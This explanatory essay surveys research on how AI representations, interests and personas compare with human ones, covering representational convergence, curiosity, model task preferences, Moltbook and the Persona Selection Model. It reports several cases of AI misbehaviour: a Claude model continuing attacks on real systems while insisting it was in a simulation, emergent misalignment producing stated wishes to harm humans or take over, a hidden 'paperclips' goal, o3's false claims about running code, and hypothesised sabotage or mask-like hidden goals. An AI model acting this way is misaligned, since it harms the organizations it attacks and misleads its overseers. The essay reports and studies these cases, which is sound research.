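People have words for estimates, last digits and rhymes. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether models also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and call these xeno-representations. If M is the set of distinctions that a model represents and uses, and H is the part of M that people can adequately interpret, the xeno-representations are the rest, M \ H.

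They argue by counting that many such distinctions are possible. At any point in its computation, a network is in some internal state, which is a list of numbers. Any set of possible states defines a property, because a state is either in the set or not. One set might contain all the states in which the model is representing Paris, while another might be a random collection. Three possible states give 2³ = 8 sets, and N states give 2ᴺ.

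If the numbers can vary continuously, there are infinitely many states. A theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor then implies that even an infinite list couldn't include every set of states. But an infinite list could include every description, because descriptions are finite strings of symbols and can be listed in order of length. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, so some properties have no description.

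Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite number of states. Someone could in principle describe any property by listing the states that have it, but the list could be impossibly long. A state made up of just 100 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible values, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This shows that a network's states can be divided in ways nobody could describe, but it doesn't show that a trained model uses any of those divisions. Almost all of them are as arbitrary as a random selection of names from a phone book. Pierucci and colleagues count something as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in what the model computes. They accept that it is an empirical question whether any xeno-representations meet this standard.

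The counting argument doesn't single out alien minds, because it would also apply to a human brain or a tank of water, both of which have a huge number of possible states. And a trained network computes every distinction it uses with a finite set of weights, so those distinctions have finite descriptions. The counting argument can't show whether people could understand the distinctions, which remains an open question.

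To find a real case, researchers would have to identify an internal structure that recurs in different contexts, show that changing it has specific effects on the output, and find no stable human interpretation of it. Pierucci and colleagues give only hypothetical examples, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. A person might call all of these violated expectations, but the model could be tracking something more precise.

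Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers keep finding familiar concepts inside models because of how they search. Many methods start with a human label, such as "refusal" or "deception", and look for an internal pattern that matches it. Even when a method starts without labels, researchers tend to count it as successful if people can name what it finds. This is a fair warning about the existing evidence, including the features that Lindsey and colleagues labelled by hand. But it explains only how researchers could have missed xeno-representations, and gives no reason to think there are any.

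Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents learning to cooperate invented codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents that had first learned a human language drifted away from it when their training rewarded only success at a task. These results suggest that a system may rely less on human concepts when its training stops depending on human language, although a code that is hard to read may still express only ideas that people could understand.

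### Do different models represent the world alike?

There is also evidence that models resemble one another, even when they learn from different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's theory that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

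To test this, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same with each caption. The two kinds of list can't be compared directly, so the researchers compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, the items of the same kind with the most similar lists. If the pictures closest to a picture of a lighthouse match the captions closest to its caption, both models represent the same things as similar to a lighthouse. They found that more capable language models matched vision models more closely.

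The agreement was far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on this test, so on average only one or two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give a score of about 0.01.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Larger models usually represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and some measures give longer lists higher similarity scores by chance. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a larger model has more chances to get a high score by luck.

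To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, then recalculated the scores many times to find a threshold that chance would rarely exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.4 and the maximum is 1, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.25.

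Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole pattern of similarities across the collection. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

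Koepke and colleagues doubt that even shared neighbours are evidence of fine-grained agreement. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars to choose from, a vision model might pick one in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models didn't show this drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

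Two later papers dispute parts of this picture. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model. It found growing agreement across the whole collection about which items were linked, but much less agreement about the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. It also found that calibrating the best match across layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, this calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. When the paper compared fixed layers instead, the calibrated trend kept its direction, so it considers global convergence an open question.

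Agreement on broad categories is the best-supported finding, but most of this research compares models with other models. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could agree on a distinction that people don't make. Models could also agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured agreement may be spurious correlation. A more direct test would compare models with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the same representation of reality, larger models and models trained on a broader set of tasks should match brain activity better.

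### What a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described another possible likeness between models and people. According to Pierucci and colleagues, Gurnee's team used a tool called the Jacobian lens to find patterns of internal activity that make particular words more likely later in a model's output. Together these patterns form what the team calls J-space, a part of the model's internal activity that can influence what it reports. The team describes J-space as a form of global workspace, a term from a theory of the human mind in which information becomes available for reasoning and speech once the brain broadcasts it widely.

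People can't report most of what their brains do. For example, nobody can describe what their neurons do when they recognize a friend's face. A model that could report only some of what goes on inside it would be like a person in that respect, though the things it could report might be different.

Activity outside J-space isn't necessarily alien. Claude's explanation of its sum left out the estimate "near 92", which anyone can understand. Being left out of a model's report doesn't make something a xeno-representation, which would be hard to put into words even in an attempt to report everything.

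### What "alien" means

Pierucci and colleagues separate several things that people mean when they call AI alien. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI used the phrase "alien mind" in 2026 for an intelligence that comes from a process very different from biology and has strengths that don't match ours. GPT-6 Astra's uneven test scores fit that description, but they don't show that the model uses concepts people lack.

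Others use "alien" to describe an AI's goals. One hypothesis is that a language model has its own agency behind the human-like character it presents, with goals that could be "alien or inscrutable". A goal can be strange but still easy to understand, as in Bostrom's example of an AI whose only final goal is to count grains of sand.

An idea can also be alien because people were unlikely to think of it. Artiles and colleagues use "alien" for scientifically sound research directions that existing research communities probably wouldn't produce. Once someone writes such an idea down, scientists can understand and test it like any other.

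Xeno-representations would be alien in a stronger sense, because people would lack the concept even with the evidence in front of them. Researchers would struggle to tell a concept that people can't hold from one that nobody has learned yet. Musicians and doctors learn to make distinctions they once couldn't, and a researcher who studied an unfamiliar feature for long enough might too.

Claude's way of adding doesn't fit any of these meanings very well. It combines familiar ideas into an unfamiliar procedure. So far, there is much better evidence for that kind of difference than for concepts humans can't understand.

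### Imagining oneself in the system's place

People often predict what someone will do by imagining themselves in that person's position. This can work for an AI when the task has few good answers. Anyone who can add can predict that Claude will answer 95, because the arithmetic determines the answer however the model computes it. It can also work when the model reproduces something people commonly write. When asked to explain the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, as a person probably would.

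Assuming that a system thinks as humans do is less useful for predicting its mistakes than its correct answers. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will get 85 for 36 + 59, but can't make that mistake on 31 + 52, where there is nothing to carry. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit could also get 85 if its estimate was too low, and could be wrong by ten on 31 + 52 for the same reason. Lindsey and colleagues didn't report a test of this, but the example shows how two methods that agree on correct answers can lead us to expect different errors. Adversarial examples are a more extreme case, because a person looking at the altered photograph would see no reason to expect an error.

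Imagining oneself in the system's place can also mislead when the system's own words seem to confirm the conclusion. In 2026, Anthropic investigated cases in which it had told Claude models they were in simulated cybersecurity exercises without internet access, but a faulty set-up let them reach real organizations' systems. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. A person who sincerely believed that might be expected to stop on learning the truth. But Pierucci and colleagues recount that making it clearer that the environment was real didn't reliably stop the attacks, and that Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone.

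## What would such a system pay attention to and find interesting?

Evolution shaped what people notice, as it shaped their motives. Newborn babies turn to follow a face-like pattern more readily than a scrambled version. Adults at a noisy party sometimes catch their own name in a conversation they weren't following. People are also quick to notice sudden movement, the smell of food, and signs that someone looks down on them.

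Training makes different things stand out to a language model than to a person. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text, which strengthens its response to anything that helps with prediction. An opening bracket 300 words back matters because a closing one will probably follow. Claude 3.5 Haiku used a journal's volume number, which most readers would skip, to work out the year of publication. Later training rewards answers that people approve of or that pass automatic checks, so whatever affects those results becomes important too.

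Faces, threats, food and status can still matter to such a system. Human writing is full of them, and a model that didn't track who had threatened whom would predict the rest of a novel badly. But a threat in the novel matters to the model because it affects which words are likely to follow, not because it puts the model in danger.

### "Attention" in a transformer

"Attention" is also the name of an operation in the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Text enters the network as tokens, each about a word or part of a word. At each token, the network calculates a weight for that token and every earlier one. The weights add up to 1, and the network mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. At the word "it" in "The cup fell off the table and it broke", the network might give "cup" a weight of 0.7 and "table" 0.1, and divide the remaining 0.2 among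 the other words so far. The network runs many of these calculations in parallel, with different weights.

Attention in a transformer differs from human attention. Someone listening to one conversation misses most of another one nearby, and can decide to switch. A transformer calculates weights at every token, however dull the text, and a large weight on a comma doesn't mean the model finds commas interesting. We learn more about what a system attends to in the ordinary sense from its behavior, such as which facts change its answers, what it looks up, and which tasks it picks.

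### What a fact is worth

Decision theorists can calculate whether a fact is worth finding out. Its value of information is the expected result of deciding with the fact, minus the expected result of deciding without it.

Suppose a file worth 10 to an agent is equally likely to be on either of two servers, and the agent can open only one. If it guesses, its expected result is ½ × 10 = 5. If it first learns which server holds the file, it will get 10. The information is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5, and the agent should give up anything up to 5 for it. Following a tip that is right 80% of the time gives an expected result of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the tip is worth 8 − 5 = 3.

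Knowing the weather is worth 0, because the agent would make the same choice in rain or sunshine. That can change if a storm can cut the power. Suppose a storm is certain to knock out one of the servers, with even odds for each, regardless of where the file is. An agent that guesses has a one-in-four chance of picking a server that both works and holds the file, so its expected result is 2.5. With a forecast, it can pick the server that will stay on, which brings the expected result back to 5, so the forecast is worth 2.5.

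A fact has value in this sense only if learning it might change what the agent does, so a risk of power cuts isn't enough by itself. If the agent already knew that a storm could only hit the first server, it could open the second and ignore the forecast.

An agent built to work this way would attend to physical facts only where they could change its choices. That might still be a lot of attention. An AI that scheduled deliveries would check the weather constantly, while one that proved theorems might never need to. The same rule applies to digital facts, so the theorem prover would have no use for most of what is on the internet.

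### Does a mind need curiosity?

People often can't tell what a fact is good for before they learn it, and they often investigate things because they enjoy finding out. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, looks into it for no particular reason and finds treasure. A mind that only did calculations might seem certain to miss the treasure.

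They answer that such a mind could learn from cases like this one. It could notice that some kinds of oddity often matter, and decide to always investigate strange squawks from the bathroom but investigate discoloured ground only when that takes little effort. It wouldn't have to enjoy any of this. They add that human curiosity isn't especially good at picking out what is useful. Students are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, even though it is much more useful than stories about Thor.

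Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a system rewarded early in training for exploring might come to value some kinds of exploration for their own sake, though probably not in the way humans do. They still think a superintelligence will most likely choose what to investigate by calculating the benefit, partly because that is the most efficient method. The claim about efficiency is less convincing, because estimating the benefit of every possible inquiry takes time and computing power. A rough drive to look at unfamiliar things might be more efficient, even for a very capable system.

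Others who work on AI think that learning in a complicated environment requires a built-in drive, because other rewards are too rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb ladders and get past a rolling skull to reach the first key. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never reaches it, so it has almost no rewards to learn from.

One candidate for the built-in drive is curiosity, which programmers usually define as a reward for meeting things the agent can't yet predict, or for getting better at predicting them. Another is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined in 2005 as how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. If four actions reliably lead to four different situations, the agent has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. In a locked cupboard, where every action leads to the same situation, it has none. An agent with this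 drive tries to stay in situations where its actions can lead to many different outcomes.

Supporters think that curiosity and empowerment explain much of human behavior, from children's play to the pursuit of money and status, both of which give people more influence over what happens next. Critics reply that curiosity isn't directed at anything in particular, so a curious agent might ignore the world and run Rule 110 forever. Rule 110 is a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells that produces increasingly complicated patterns. Critics think people don't do this partly because they are also born with tendencies to attend to other people, such as a special response to the sound of speech.

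Supporters answer that babies hear so much speech that they would learn about it anyway. They also think empowerment would keep an agent from getting absorbed in patterns, because it rewards affecting the world instead of just predicting it. But the things within reach of an AI that worked entirely online would be files, accounts and people's replies. Empowerment would draw it to physical things only if it could affect them online and observe the results.

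The two sides are partly describing different stages of learning. A system that knows nothing may need a drive to explore before it can estimate what anything is worth, and could rely on those estimates later. Language models are also evidence against the claim that every capable learner needs built-in curiosity. They learn a lot by predicting text, without a separate reward for exploring, because the people who wrote the text had already explored.

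### The noisy TV

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested curiosity by training agents in 54 environments, mostly video games, with prediction error as the only reward. The worse an agent predicted what would happen next, the more reward it got. The agents did surprisingly well in many of the games. Dying sent them back to the beginning, which they could already predict, so they learned to stay alive in order to see something new.

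The researchers also tried a virtual maze, where they combined curiosity with a reward for reaching the end. They put a television on a wall and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so switching channels kept producing reward. Agents took far longer to learn to reach the end of the maze with the television than without it, although some eventually managed. This is known as the noisy-TV problem.

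Researchers have tried several ways to stop noise from being rewarding:

- Jürgen Schmidhuber had already suggested in 1991 that a curious agent should get its reward for improving its predictions, not for being wrong. Random noise soon becomes boring under this rule, because predictions of it never improve. The difficulty is in measuring improvement reliably.
- Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation. A network with fixed, random weights turns each picture into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. Its errors are large for unfamiliar pictures and shrink for familiar ones, so the agent no longer has to guess which picture comes next. The method beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge*, although a screen that kept showing entirely new pictures could still hold the agent's attention.
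- Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained several prediction models and rewarded the agent for finding situations where they disagreed. Faced with pure noise, the models all learn to predict the average, and the disagreement disappears.
- Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2022) had the agent estimate how unpredictable each situation was, and subtracted that from its reward.

These methods help an agent ignore randomness, but they don't direct it towards the physical world. Rule 110 and mathematics aren't random, so an agent rewarded for learning might find plenty to learn in either.

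### What models do when nobody sets a task

In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of connecting two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 and leaving them to talk, with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the two copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations, an average of 96 times each. By 30 turns, most pairs had moved on to thanking each other profusely and writing about cosmic unity, sometimes in Sanskrit, emoji (one conversation contained 2,725 spirals) or blank space.

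Anthropic calls this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it didn't intentionally train the model for it. The set-up may have contributed. Each copy opened by remarking that it was talking to another AI, which made the nature of AI an obvious subject. The copies also had exactly the same habits, so a slight leaning could grow with every reply. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before they reached the spiritual stage. The same state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a task or role in them.

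In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) repeated the experiment with seven other models, running five 60-message conversations for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the spiritual stage in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't reach it. So the pattern isn't limited to Anthropic's models, and not all of them show it. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models being tested, to judge which stage each conversation had reached. They didn't run these conversations with the two most capable models in their study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

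They also gave eight models a questionnaire psychologists use to measure basic beliefs about the world. One of its scales, "Enticing", measures the belief that the world is abundant and worth exploring rather than dull. The models scored lower on average than a sample of 5,171 people, though every model scored higher on this scale than on the other three. This is weak evidence about curiosity, since a model can describe the world as fascinating without choosing to learn more about it.

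A model left alone with its own notes may start a project or study itself instead of turning to mysticism. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. He ran each model three times, for ten rounds per run. The models could save notes for later rounds and message the person running the system. In seven of the 18 runs, including all six with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the model set itself a project. In four others it ran experiments on itself, and in the remaining seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, it philosophized about its own nature.

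One o3 run began with ant colonies. The model soon moved on to algorithms based on them, invented a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, and wrote a program to simulate it. It couldn't run the program in that set-up, so it reread the code and found four bugs. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted what it would do first in the next round, got it wrong, and treated the failure as an exciting discovery about itself.

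Szeider told the model to choose what to explore, but the prompt also described it as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles, so when the model wrote about its own existence, it may just have been staying on topic. The model also had no camera, web access or other source of new facts about the world, so it could hardly have spent its time observing the world.

### Which tasks models choose

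Letting a model choose between two tasks avoids some of these problems. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, subject and likely effect on the world, along with options to do nothing. The model ranked 87.2% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of beneficial ones. It tended to prefer open invitations such as "Do anything you like" to specific instructions, but had no consistent preference between subjects. Its favourites included a monologue by a time traveller, a guide to building a cheap water filter and a design for a deep-sea creature.

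Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models from ten providers and made each model start on the task it had picked. In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Some jobs were tedious, such as alphabetizing words or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones that needed the same amount of writing. The difference was larger for more capable models. *Social Priors* (2026) calls tedium the largest known preference in this area of research.

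In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 180 real Quora questions and 20 "leisure" questions. To make the leisure questions, the researchers let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to work out questions that would lead to similar answers. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 models disliked making ethical judgments and recommending products. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically large enough that it would choose the favourite 97% of the time.

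The models' apparent preference for leisure questions could partly be a preference for good writing. A language model helped write those questions, while people wrote the others, and the study also found that models prefer well-written questions.

In the third experiment, the most relevant to the physical world, the models chose between work tasks from different industries. They favoured professional, scientific and technical services, and avoided real estate, retail and finance. Manufacturing and health care ranked near the middle. If the models avoided tasks involving physical objects or bodies, those two should have ranked near the bottom. But the models only had to write about machines and patients, so the result doesn't show whether they would care what happened to either.

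Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But people often complain in writing about tedious work, and models learn from that writing.

It also isn't clear that a model has one set of tastes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' choices can go in circles, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. No single ranking can explain such choices, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. Wang and colleagues found fewer circles in more capable models. The models they tested also often favoured an option because of whether it was listed first or second, and the researchers corrected for this when calculating their scores.

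### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents appeared to debate their own consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and announce that humanity was obsolete. Many people took this as a glimpse of what AIs talk about among themselves.

Most of the posts were less exotic. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), Dube, Zhu and colleagues collected 361,605 posts by 47,379 agents over 23 days. Of the English posts they could sort by topic, 21.3% were about AI agents themselves, and 62.9% were about outside subjects such as technology and finance. These outside subjects rarely included things like rivers or weather. In a sample of 300 posts that the researchers read, 103 were about the agent's own job, 93 were about science and technology (mostly AI and cryptocurrency), and about 120 were promotion or attempts to build a following.

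The agents still talked about themselves a lot compared with people. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared how people and Moltbook agents discussed the same four broad subjects. People responded to particular cultural or personal situations, whereas the agents often turned the discussion to AI identity or meaning.

The software that ran the agents encouraged this. Dube and colleagues examined a typical agent, which received about 25,300 tokens of instructions and background each time it ran, before it saw any posts. A post of ordinary length made up less than 0.8% of what it read. Files near the start contained lines such as "You're becoming someone" and "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". Every few hours, the agent also fetched new instructions from Moltbook that told it to upvote generously and leave thoughtful comments. An agent that kept reading this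 would probably write about identity and memory whatever its own interests were. However, Dube and colleagues inferred the influence by matching the files to the posts, and didn't test what agents wrote without the files.

People also wrote or prompted some of the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, but security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw let people post directly as any agent.

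Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate human influence from the timing of posts. An agent left to itself wakes on a schedule, so its posts should be evenly spaced unless a person tells it to post at other times. For each of 9,838 agents, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Equal gaps give 0, and erratic gaps give more than 1. By this measure, 15.3% of the agents looked autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% looked human-influenced (above 1). Li also traced six of the viral stories, including the religion, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

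Timing is only indirect evidence of whether a person is running an agent. An agent might post irregularly because its software crashed or because it found nothing worth saying, and one that posts on a regular schedule may still be following instructions a person wrote. Li's best check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward, as one would expect if people were actively running them.

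Even without any human prompting, the models would still have been trained on human writing. One Moltbook agent complained that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". Dube and colleagues point out that the complaint is accurate, since the agent did lose whatever it hadn't saved. They think the distress comes from the language, which people developed to write about their own forgetting and death.

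## Does learning from human text make an AI's motives human?

The Moltbook agent that complained about losing its memory learned its words from human writing. Such training may give a model only the words, or also something like the motives behind them. The second possibility is the strongest challenge to the arguments of Bostrom and Armstrong, who wrote before today's language models and mostly imagined engineers building in a chosen goal. Language model developers instead start with a network that has learned to imitate people.

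### From predicting text to playing a character

Developers make an assistant such as Claude in two steps. In pre-training, a network learns to predict how text continues, using a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum posts. In post-training, the network writes the assistant's side of conversations with users, and developers adjust it to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely.

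Pre-training, in which a network learns to predict text, already involves modelling motives. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A network can't predict what David will do without keeping track of what he wants and what Linda doesn't know. The researchers compare the pre-trained network to an author who can write a vast range of characters, which they call personas.

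According to the Persona Selection Model described by Marks and his co-authors, post-training picks out one persona, the Assistant, and refines it. Users then talk mainly to this character. The beliefs and goals expressed in its replies belong to the character, just as David's ambition belongs to David and not to the author. So reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person can make sense, even if the network that produces its text works nothing like a brain. Marks and his co-authors say the idea isn't originally theirs, and they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior it explains.

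Bostrom accepted that an AI might inherit human motives if it were built from a human template, such as a scanned brain. The Assistant would be a similar case, with human writing as the template.

Post-training could in principle give the network new goals instead of adapting a character. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect adaptation. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, though the evidence on this is mixed. One team found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models could learn to solve hard chess puzzles, apparently from scratch. Second, reusing a character is probably easier than building an agent from nothing, much as evolution made wings and flippers from the same forelimb bones.

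Measurements inside models support this account. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. When they pushed a model's activity away from the Assistant, the model seemed to lose its identity as an AI assistant.

### One bad habit, a different character

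In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests. The model then began to generate text expressing a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although this training had involved only code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

The Persona Selection Model explains it as an inference about what sort of character would write such code. Someone who secretly adds security holes when asked for an ordinary program is more likely than most people to be malicious. To use invented numbers, suppose the network starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the Assistant means well, and a malicious character is 50 times as likely to insert a security hole. After one example the odds fall to 99 to 50, and after two they fall to 99 to 2,500, or about 25 to 1 that the Assistant is malicious. This shows how training on a narrow habit could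 change the Assistant's whole character, though Marks and colleagues think it is too simple to treat training as only this kind of updating.

A follow-up experiment supports the explanation that the network is learning about the Assistant's character. Researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests to ask for it, and these models didn't become broadly misaligned. If the code alone caused the misalignment, changing the requests shouldn't have mattered. But writing insecure code for someone who asks for it is just following instructions, so it isn't evidence of a bad character. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

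The effect extends beyond malice. In one experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as though the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Another team trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

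Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause by comparing models' internal activity before and after the harmful training. They found several "misaligned persona" features, of which the "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. Marks and colleagues add that this feature is also active when a model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. The training seems to have strengthened a villainous persona that the model could already write.

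Wang's team also reversed the change by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. This is further evidence that the harmful training had mostly switched which character the model was playing. But people don't usually start wanting to conquer the world after a dishonest week at work, or lose that desire after a few hundred good deeds. So a model's characters may be human even though it doesn't switch between them the way a person changes.

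### A human character without a human body

When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 has claimed that it ran code on its own MacBook Pro and that it made a mistake while copying a number by hand. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

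Developers deliberately train some human-like behavior into their models. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm. But it is hard to see why anyone would train a model to claim that it owns a blazer. Developers would also have had little reason to reward the panic that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses while playing Pokémon, since its reasoning seems to get worse at those times. A network that models the Assistant on people would produce both behaviors.

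These are mistakes about the system's situation, and they don't show that it values a body it doesn't have. But they make it less safe to assume that an internet-based AI, lacking a body, would have no reason to care about food, forests or other people's children. A childless novelist can write a father who would die for his son. Similarly, if an assistant's goals are those of its character, and the character comes from the writing of people who care about physical things, the character might care about them too.

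Human writing also describes many machines with inhuman motives. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as "making paperclips". This goal is a common example in writing about dangerous AI, and the researchers think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. A model could therefore learn a motive from human text that no human has. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

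The Persona Selection Model also gives some support to the prediction that AIs will resent having to work without pay, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject as anthropomorphism. Marks and colleagues argue that an AI could act resentfully without the neural circuitry behind human vengefulness. If the network represents the Assistant as someone forced into menial work, it might also represent the Assistant as resentful and act as a resentful character would, including by committing sabotage. The researchers haven't seen Claude Opus 4.6 express resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product.

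### Who is playing the Assistant?

A rival view is that the Assistant character is only a mask. Its supporters picture the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a friendly human face. On this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to further those goals, much as an actor playing Hamlet could have the prince argue for higher actors' pay. Unlike an actor, though, the network could have motives very different from any person's.

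Marks and colleagues call the other extreme the operating system view. On this view, any goals belong to the Assistant, not the network. The network computes what its characters would do without having goals itself, just as the laws of physics govern people without having goals.

Between these extremes, the network might have a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could do this by playing Alice and having her lie, or by switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

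If the operating system view is right, someone who fully understood the Assistant would be surprised only by the system's mistakes, and the system's goals would change when its character did. If the shoggoth view is right, the same goals should appear behind different characters and in text where no assistant is speaking, and the system might drop the character altogether in a situation far from anything in its training. The shoggoth view is hard to rule out, though, because a shoggoth that acted well enough would behave like the Assistant in every test.

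Marks and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 outside the conversation format by giving it a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without marking it as a user's message. The model treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file's formatting, as a purely predictive network might. Marks and colleagues consider results like this evidence against a strong shoggoth view, since the model usually shows no sign of coherent goals when continuing such text.

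Another experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant an easy probability question, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the nicer task persisted across 50 versions of the message, including versions that swapped heads and tails. Before post-training, the same network typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

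The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the Assistant wasn't speaking. The network might have adopted those preferences as its own, as a shoggoth could, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over into the network's other writing. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations show which explanation is right.

The way Marks and colleagues explain inhuman mistakes also makes the Persona Selection Model difficult to test. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the language model that writes the Assistant character, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write a chemist who gets it wrong. This is plausible, but if human-like behavior supports the theory and strange behavior is only bad execution, little could count against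 it. They do say that text with a purpose other than portraying the character, such as a coded message hidden in the Assistant's words, would be evidence against it.
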